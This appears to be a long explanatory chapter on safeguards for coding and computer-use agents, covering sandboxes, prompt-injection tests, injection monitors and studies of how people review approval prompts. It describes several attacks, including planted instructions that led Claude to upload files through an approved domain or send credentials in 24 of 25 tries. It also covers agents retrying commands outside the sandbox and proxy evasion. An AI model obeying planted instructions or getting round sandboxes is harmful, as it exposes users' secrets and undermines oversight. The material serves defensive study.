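With the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the attack would go roughly as follows:

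1. The script tries to read the key. This probably succeeds, because sandboxed commands can read most of the computer unless the user has blocked particular folders.
2. The script tries to change the terminal's settings. The operating system refuses, because commands can write only to the project folder unless the user has allowed others.
3. The script tries to send the key to the attacker. It has no direct internet connection, only a link to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved domains. The attacker's domain isn't approved, so the proxy blocks the request and Claude Code asks the user about it.

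The user still has to answer a question, but it is a better one, because a request to contact an unknown domain during a build is more suspicious than the build command itself.

Anthropic stresses that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A script could send out a key it had read if only files were restricted. Restricting only the network would still let the script alter a program or settings file that the user later uses outside the sandbox, with full internet access.

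### What a sandbox doesn't protect

A sandbox offers little protection to the files an agent is supposed to work on. The model must be able to change files in the project folder, so it can also damage them. In the failed build, `rm -rf build` would run inside the boundary and delete the settings file that the user had edited by hand. Claude Code's sandbox still requires approval for an `rm` command that targets the home directory or critical system folders, but `build` is neither. Git might not be able to restore the file, because programmers usually configure it to ignore build folders.

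For this reason, Codex makes a few folders read-only even inside the project. One is `.git`, where Git stores the project's history. Without this rule, an agent could delete both the current files and the earlier versions needed to restore them.

Permitted network connections can also leak data. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and can reach only approved domains. These included `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. An attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to that account. Anthropic said the sandbox had worked perfectly, even though the data was stolen.

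Anthropic learned that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there. It now lets Cowork contact this service only with the current session's credential. The problem is harder to solve for a site such as GitHub, which many projects legitimately need and where anyone can open an account. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox also checks only the domain name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code can sometimes disguise a connection to a forbidden site as one to a permitted site.

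Neither the model nor the user can be relied on to notice such a theft. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 attempts with the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The trick resembles the shared chatbot conversations that persuaded people to paste harmful commands, except that here the user pasted English and the model wrote the commands. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

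Claude Code's sandbox applies only to terminal commands. Its built-in file tools and any MCP servers run outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains, so a user who wants to isolate those has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

### Why people widen the boundary

A sandbox controls where a command can act, so one tight enough to stop an attack will also block some ordinary work. With the usual defaults, it would block the right command for the failed build, `sudo dnf install openssl-devel`, because that command needs the internet and writes to system folders. It would still allow the harmful command, `rm -rf build`, because that acts inside the project.

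Zhong and colleagues found complaints about sandboxes that blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests letting Docker commands run outside the sandbox.

If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code's harness instructs the model to analyze the failure, and the model can retry with the `dangerouslDisableSandbox` parameter, which normally triggers an approval prompt. The user may therefore be asked to remove the boundary when they want the job finished and usually have a good reason to agree. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated requests like this push people to turn the sandbox off entirely.

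Users can make smaller exceptions instead, such as permitting one more folder or domain. OpenAI does this for its own staff. In the configuration it published in *Running Codex safely*, Codex can write anywhere in an employee's `~/development` folder and contact expected sites, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees cannot turn the sandbox off. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a mistake in one project can damage every other project in that folder.

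Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Its employees may work differently from its customers, and the number of prompts doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. But reducing prompts also matters for safety, because people pay less attention when there are many of them, and those that remain are more likely to concern something unusual.

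### The defaults of six coding agents

Whether a user gets any of this protection depends on the product and its settings. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents in 2026:

| Agent | Changing project files | Files outside the project | Built-in rules for terminal commands | Sandbox for terminal commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, refuses to write | 120 | On |
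| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

The two middle columns about files apply only to an agent's built-in file tools. Gemini CLI and Copilot look strict in those columns, but a terminal command can reach the same outside files if the sandbox is off and the command rules allow it. Cursor looks lax, but its sandbox restricts terminal commands by default. The number of rules is a poor measure of safety, since even a long list can't cover every way to delete a file.

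Only Codex and Cursor turn the sandbox on by default, and both offer to rerun failed commands outside it. Claude Code users have to turn it on with `/sandbox`. If the sandbox then can't start, for example because a Linux user hasn't installed bubblewrap, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Organizations can configure Claude Code to stop instead.

### Reviewing changes before they become permanent

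Zhong and colleagues propose to replace most approval prompts with a way to undo an agent's changes. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. The agent appears to change or delete files as usual, but YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the originals untouched until the user accepts the changes. It also saves a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it.

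Undoing a change doesn't protect secrets, because an attacker who has read a key still has it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a program reads anything in their home directory that no rule covers yet. In the `cargo build` example, it would ask whether to allow access to the SSH key, a question most programmers could answer correctly.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

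In the failed build, YoloFS would keep the settings file until the user had reviewed the deletion of the `build` folder. This restores the check that users made when they read commands before pasting them, and improves it, since they see what a command did and not only its wording. But a build folder can contain thousands of files, and the user would still have to notice the settings file among them.

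## Computer use: the model operates the screen

YoloFS can undo an agent's changes to files, but it can't take back an email or an order placed with an online shop. Agents had been able to send emails and place orders since 2023, but only if a developer had connected the model to the service. Computer use removes that limit by having the model look at pictures of a screen and work the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any program or website that a person can. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model needs no special connection to each operating system or website.

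### From a screenshot to a click

Suppose a user asks an agent to order printer ink. With the tools in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current guide for developers, the loop would go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a set of 17 tools, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `zoom`.
2. The model calls `screenshot`, and the harness returns a picture of the screen.
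3. The model finds the shop's search box in the picture, calls `left_click` with its position, and then calls `type` with the words "printer ink".
4. The harness clicks and types, and answers each call with a short text such as `OK`.
5. The model asks for a new screenshot to see what happened, and the loop repeats until it replies in ordinary text.

Technically this is still function calling, but the arguments contain much less information. The call to `send_email` in the earlier example gave an address and a message. A click gives only a position:

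```json
{ "name": "left_click", "input": { "coordinate": [512, 742] } }
```

The two numbers are the distances in pixels from the left and top of the picture. The call would be the same whether that spot held a link to the next page of results or the button that pays for the ink. A harness can't check the recipient against a list or cap the price, because the call contains neither. A call that types text gives the harness a little more information, but "12" could be a quantity or a house number.

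This also makes it hard to add a confirmation step. With function calling, a developer can ask the user for confirmation just before the line of code that sends the email, but with computer use no particular line sends the email or pays for the ink. The harness could request confirmation before every click, but an order may take dozens of clicks, nearly all harmless. It could read the button's label in the browser, or have a second model examine the screenshot, but a label such as "Continue" may not show whether the click will place the order. Anthropic advised developers to have a person confirm consequential decisions. OpenAI trained the model to recognize consequential clicks and request confirmation first, so the user's chance to refuse depended largely on whether the model recognized them.

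### When the picture and the screen differ

A model can also choose the right button and still miss it, and one cause is scaling. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* explains that the company's software shrinks large screenshots before the model sees them. If the real screen is twice as wide as the picture, a button 1,200 pixels from the left edge appears at 600. A harness that doesn't convert the position back will click at 600 instead of 1,200.

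Another cause is timing. Anthropic has compared the model's view to a flipbook, because the model receives a series of still pictures and can miss a notification that appears and disappears between them. The screen can also change while the model is choosing its next action, so a click meant for the page may land on a pop-up that has just appeared. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) proposes a "watcher" that compares the screenshot the agent used with the current screen just before the click. It checks, for example, whether something now covers the target, whether the button is greyed out, and whether the page is still loading. People do this automatically because they look at the button while clicking it.

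### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a public beta in October 2024. Its post *Developing a computer use model* explained that Claude could now use people's existing tools, whereas developers had previously built tools to suit the model. Anthropic had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

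Claude was still weak at using computers. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model and 70–75% for people. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

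Anthropic's main security worry was prompt injection, since any text on the screen might contain an attacker's instructions. The company argued that releasing computer use early was probably safer than waiting, because everyone could start working on such problems before more capable models made them more serious. This is a reasonable argument for a beta, but it holds only if developers take precautions in the meantime.

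The precautions Anthropic recommends to developers have changed little since *Computer use*, the 2025 edition of its guide. Anthropic now advises developers to consider running the model in a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keeping sensitive data such as login details away from it, and limiting it to approved websites. It also advises them to consider having a person confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies, paying or agreeing to terms of service. The first three precautions work without anyone watching, but an agent without login details or access to most websites can't do much of what people want from it, such as answering their email.

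### Operator: confirm, take over or watch

OpenAI launched Operator on January 23, 2025, for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Operator used a remote browser, so it could act on websites but could not reach the files on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes several points at which the user had to intervene.

Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter a password or payment details, or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. OpenAI took no screenshots during a takeover, so the model never saw the password. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes a demonstration in which Operator reserved a dinner table, called an Uber and bought concert tickets, handing control to the user for sensitive details.

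Operator was also supposed to ask for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the attacks on plugins, obtained a copy of OpenAI's instructions to the model, which Willison (2025) quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The instructions required the model to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This is sensible if the final page shows everything that matters and the user reads it.

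On email and some other sensitive sites, Operator required "watch mode", which paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page. This partly restored the default under copy-paste, where nothing happens if the user walks away. But the software could not detect whether an active user was paying attention. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transfers and decisions about job applications.

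### How often Operator erred, and how often it asked

The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. The model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and put the wrong item in a food order.

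OpenAI then tested how often the finished model asked for confirmation when it should, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked 92% of the time on average. In a separate test with artificial examples, it refused 94% of the tasks that OpenAI considered too risky to attempt.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake when asked. They may catch nearly every absurd purchase, but a user in a hurry could easily approve a medication reminder with the wrong date, because it looks much like a correct one.

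To test prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, the model followed the planted instructions in 62% of them. Adding written warnings to its own instructions lowered this to 47%, and all of OpenAI's changes to the model together lowered it to 23%, or about seven scenarios. These percentages don't show how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already worked. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning.

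A separate monitor checked the screen and paused the task if it detected a possible prompt injection. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions. OpenAI had raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day after a session revealed new attacks, which suggests that the monitor might do worse on attacks nobody had tried yet. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If these errors were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of being needlessly interrupted.

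In March 2025, OpenAI released the model to selected developers, who could let it operate a whole computer, not just a browser. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, and OpenAI warned that it was not yet very reliable at this. The company recommended that developers have a person oversee the model and run it in a virtual machine, because a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a developer's own computer than in a remote browser.

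In May, OpenAI (2025) gave Operator a new model based on o3 and repeated the tests. The model now prompted the user for confirmation 94% of the time, and every time for financial transactions. Its susceptibility to injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31.

### ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent". The agent had a visual browser, a faster text-based browser, a terminal and connections to apps such as Gmail. It could repeat a task on a schedule and notify the user's phone when it had finished. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the overall risk was higher than with Operator, because the agent had more tools and more people could use it.

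OpenAI kept confirmations, takeovers and watch mode. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so that an injected instruction could not steal from it, and allowed the terminal to download only images and certain datasets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with both versions of Operator. The table gives the injection results as the share of attacks that succeeded against the model in its visual browser:

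| Test | Operator, January 2025 | Operator with o3, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Followed irrelevant planted instructions | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Leaked data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Fetched private data and leaked it | 42% | 25% | 33% |

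ChatGPT agent was better than the May version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but slightly or clearly worse on everything else in the table. The last row describes the most dangerous kind of attack, in which the agent looks for the secret itself, as ChatGPT did when Rehberger's web page made it read a user's email. A third of these attacks succeeded against the model. The injection tests excluded OpenAI's other defenses, such as monitors and confirmations, so the complete product would have done better. The scenarios came from red teaming and were probably harder than those most users would encounter.

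The confirmation test gave equal weight to trivial and serious actions. When OpenAI tested critical actions separately, ChatGPT agent requested confirmation before every financial transaction and permission change, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also believed that flaws in the test made the 91% result too low. So by mid-2025, the model rarely failed to request confirmation before an obviously important action, but injections remained a harder problem because an attacker could try to steal data through steps that did not look important.

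### Computer use in 2026

These figures describe models that are now long out of date. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the model version. These results look much better, but the attacks were different from those of 2025 and not limited to screens, so the numbers don't show exactly how much models have improved.

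A low rate still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If someone could make 20 independent attempts at the 3.77% rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 54%

The real chance is probably lower, since a trick that fails on a model once will tend to fail on it again. But planting text on web pages is easy, and an agent that reads hundreds of pages may come across many attempts.

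Computer use has left beta on Anthropic's own platform. Classifiers now scan what the tools return, including screenshots, and if they find a likely prompt injection, they prompt Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers whose agents run without a person present can ask Anthropic to turn this off. Anthropic still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds on a page, even if they conflict with the user's.

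Claude can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. This saves time, but Anthropic notes that a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn. A harness that asks a person to confirm consequential actions therefore has to check before each action in the batch, and must still determine which clicks are consequential.

### What websites had relied on

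Many websites are designed for a person who will see the total before buying something or make a choice about cookies. Online surveys depend most directly on a person being present. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity in February 2026. With only a minimal instruction, Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey in all ten attempts. Some surveys block copying and pasting to make it harder for participants to use a chatbot, but an agent that reads the screen and types doesn't need to paste.

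A website can't always detect that a visitor is an agent. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent's requests can describe its browser as ordinary Chrome. The requests also carry a digital signature that identifies the agent more reliably, but only to websites that check for it.

The logged-in session matters more for the user's safety. When somebody logs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser and treats later requests that include it as that person's. Takeover mode keeps the password from the model, as copying by hand did. But a user who copied by hand also chose each command to run. After a takeover, the model can click on anything in the account until the session ends.

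Willison (2025) describes an attack in which planted instructions sent Operator to the forum Hacker News, where the user was already logged in, so the attacker didn't need the password. Operator read the user's private email address there and leaked it through a text box. Willison was uneasy that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, since people easily forget to delete them. ChatGPT agent kept them too, unless the user cleared them in the settings or the website's policy made them expire.

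### Do people watching an agent notice trouble?

Computer use happens on a visible screen, which gives users a protection that many other tools lack. Most people find a shop's checkout page easier to judge than a terminal command, and with ChatGPT agent they could interrupt or take over at any time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such controls, along with a preview of the agent's plan and confirmation of risky steps. But an interruption helps only if it comes in time, because an agent carries on unless the user stops it or the software pauses.

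In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. They built 16 sites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into something they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, approve Operator's actions by letting it play, or object by skipping the task.

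Participants avoided the manipulation more often when watching Operator than when working alone on ten of the 16 sites, equally often on four, and less often on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, apparently including the ties.) This sounds like good news for supervision, but Operator deserves much of the credit. In an earlier test without supervision, it had avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. If the recordings showed the same behavior, then on the 11 sites the participants only had to let Operator continue. The other five are a better test of the person:

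| Manipulation | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| An optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Supervision helped on four of these five sites, but on three of them at least half of the watchers still fell for the manipulation. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one or two people could change a percentage considerably. Participants also used fictional personal details and had no money at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at home.

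Watching also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. An agent could explain more, but one participant interviewed for *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) warned that too much information could overwhelm users.

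*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied ways of showing people the steps an agent had taken. One design helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence, according to a summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The latter paper also cites a study in which people rarely noticed that an attacker was using a compromised agent to deceive them. It is also hard to tell from people's behavior how closely they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), whose controlled experiment concerned programming, not screen agents, points out that even a long exchange with an agent may consist of automatic requests for corrections.

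Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues mostly stepped in when Operator did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise tended to let it continue. When Operator stopped and asked, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the proposed action and then confirmed it.

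## Approval prompts: how well people review actions before they run

The people who watched Operator shop saw only a handful of approval prompts, but users of coding agents may have to answer hundreds in one session, according to Zhong and colleagues.

### Approving is easier than copying

In principle, an approval prompt still lets the user read each action and choose whether to run it, as Auto-GPT's did, but it makes approving easier than refusing. Someone who copies commands by hand can skip one by doing nothing, which is how the user with the failed build saved the settings file: they didn't paste the second command. With a prompt, the agent has already prepared the action, so approving it takes one keypress, while refusing interrupts the job and may mean explaining what to do instead. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*,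 and one complained that without broader permissions "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A refusal is also ambiguous. A user who refuses `rm -rf build` may want to keep the folder, or may object only to that command. An agent that treats the refusal as applying only to the command will look for another way to delete the folder. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

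An approval can cover more than the user has in mind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* distinguishes prompts about a single tool call from permissions that last a whole session, such as Claude Code's "always allow". With a session-long permission, one click also approves requests that the agent has not made yet.

The text of a command may not reveal its effect, even when a user copies it by hand. With an agent, the missing information often lies in earlier steps that the user did not carry out. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the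 file name is unremarkable, but a user who had copied the rows by hand would have known what was in the file.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

The most direct evidence on how well people review commands is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

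Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier rather than the user decides whether an action may run.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

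| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people added very little to the classifier. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, which raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. At their average rate they would have caught 16, so these commands may have been harder for people too.

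The testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts. Some of the drop may instead be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

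The 13.6% figure may not hold for developers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where these testers were. The testers were also paid, and may have wanted to finish the task and collect their fee. But they knew somebody was evaluating their work, which might have made them more careful than usual.

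Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little without a measure of how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

Even if real developers were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice conflicts less with the result than it seems to, because choosing to check a few important actions is very different from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

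### What approval rates measure

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic sees this contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

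An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review commands. Suppose that 3% of an agent's commands are bad. A perfectly attentive user would reject those and approve the other 97%. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random, without reading any, would also approve 97%, but would let through nearly all the bad commands. To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which commands should have been rejected, which is why Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its usage statistics.

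The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure attention either. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before most of the work, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for something different. A user might reject a plan for being too complicated and never notice that it contained a dangerous step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People probably do read plans more closely than commands, because plans let them judge the things they already care about, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show this.

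### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Programmers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reading the code can't make up for missing a harmful action, because the action may leave no trace in the finished program. For example, an agent could read a password file and send the contents to a stranger.

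Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more freely may run into more trouble, so the association doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands.

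In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator's rights. The install command in the failed build required those rights.

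These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different, but people also tend to describe their habits as better than they are. Because their interviewees described fatigue, Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone may approve the same sort of command 40 times only because they are tired.

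### When people expect trouble

Under favorable conditions, people can do much better than Anthropic's testers. For *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. The average player caught two in three of the threats.

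Players were best at spotting obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, and missed only 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of the commands that overstepped the task, such as one that displayed the user's cloud credentials. The most successful threat was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. It runs whatever a project's settings file lists under the name "analyze", which in the game included sending data to an outside server. The game showed the script just above the prompt, but most players evidently didn't read it or didn't see the danger.

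Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build output, 45% of the time. As with `rm -rf build`, players could only guess whether the folder contained anything valuable. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only about one in five did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

This game ran on a personal blog, and its players chose to take part. Real threats are far rarer than one in three, so it is harder to stay alert for them. The game is better evidence of which commands fool people than of how often people are fooled at work.

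### Rules that people write for themselves

If people can't pay attention to every prompt, they might do better to decide in advance which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and other everyday tasks. The tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

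One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model reviews first | Person's own rules |
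|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the group with a model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

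Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved most of what they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Private information is the clearest case, because none of the assigned tasks required it. A "never" rule would not have interfered with any task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 later let the assistant read private messages. Participants couldn't know beforehand that no task would need private information, so it was reasonable to want to decide case by case, but they were not very strict when they had to decide.

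It is unclear why this group approved more than the others. Its members saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask", so its approval rate is not directly comparable with theirs. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They reported feeling no less in control than the other groups, though they had less protection.

Overreach can also be harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and few people would consider that a mistake. No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Still, the group that decided on every action blocked more than half of the overreach, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers achieved with dangerous commands. That group had only 18 plain-language descriptions to read, and seven of them described something the user hadn't asked for.

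### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tried to improve the approval prompt. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each participant one of four prompt designs. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth connected the facts in that log into a statement of the action's consequence. For example, one statement explained that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to an auditor.

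| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information seems to help, though even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The evidence that the consequence statement improves on the log is weaker. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favor, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so there may be no effect. Both designs did equally badly when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

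At these speeds, a person would need about 55 minutes to answer 100 prompts with consequence statements, compared with 27 minutes for 100 conventional ones. Few people would keep that up, so prompts with consequence statements make more sense if the agent asks much less often. The statements must also be correct. The researchers built a separate monitor to trace where each file came from, but it missed about one in ten violations in their tests, and no prompt would have revealed those.

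### Checking the wrong thing

An attentive person can still miss a problem by checking the wrong thing. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, 36 programmers each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of the 71 attempts at these tasks that gave usable results.

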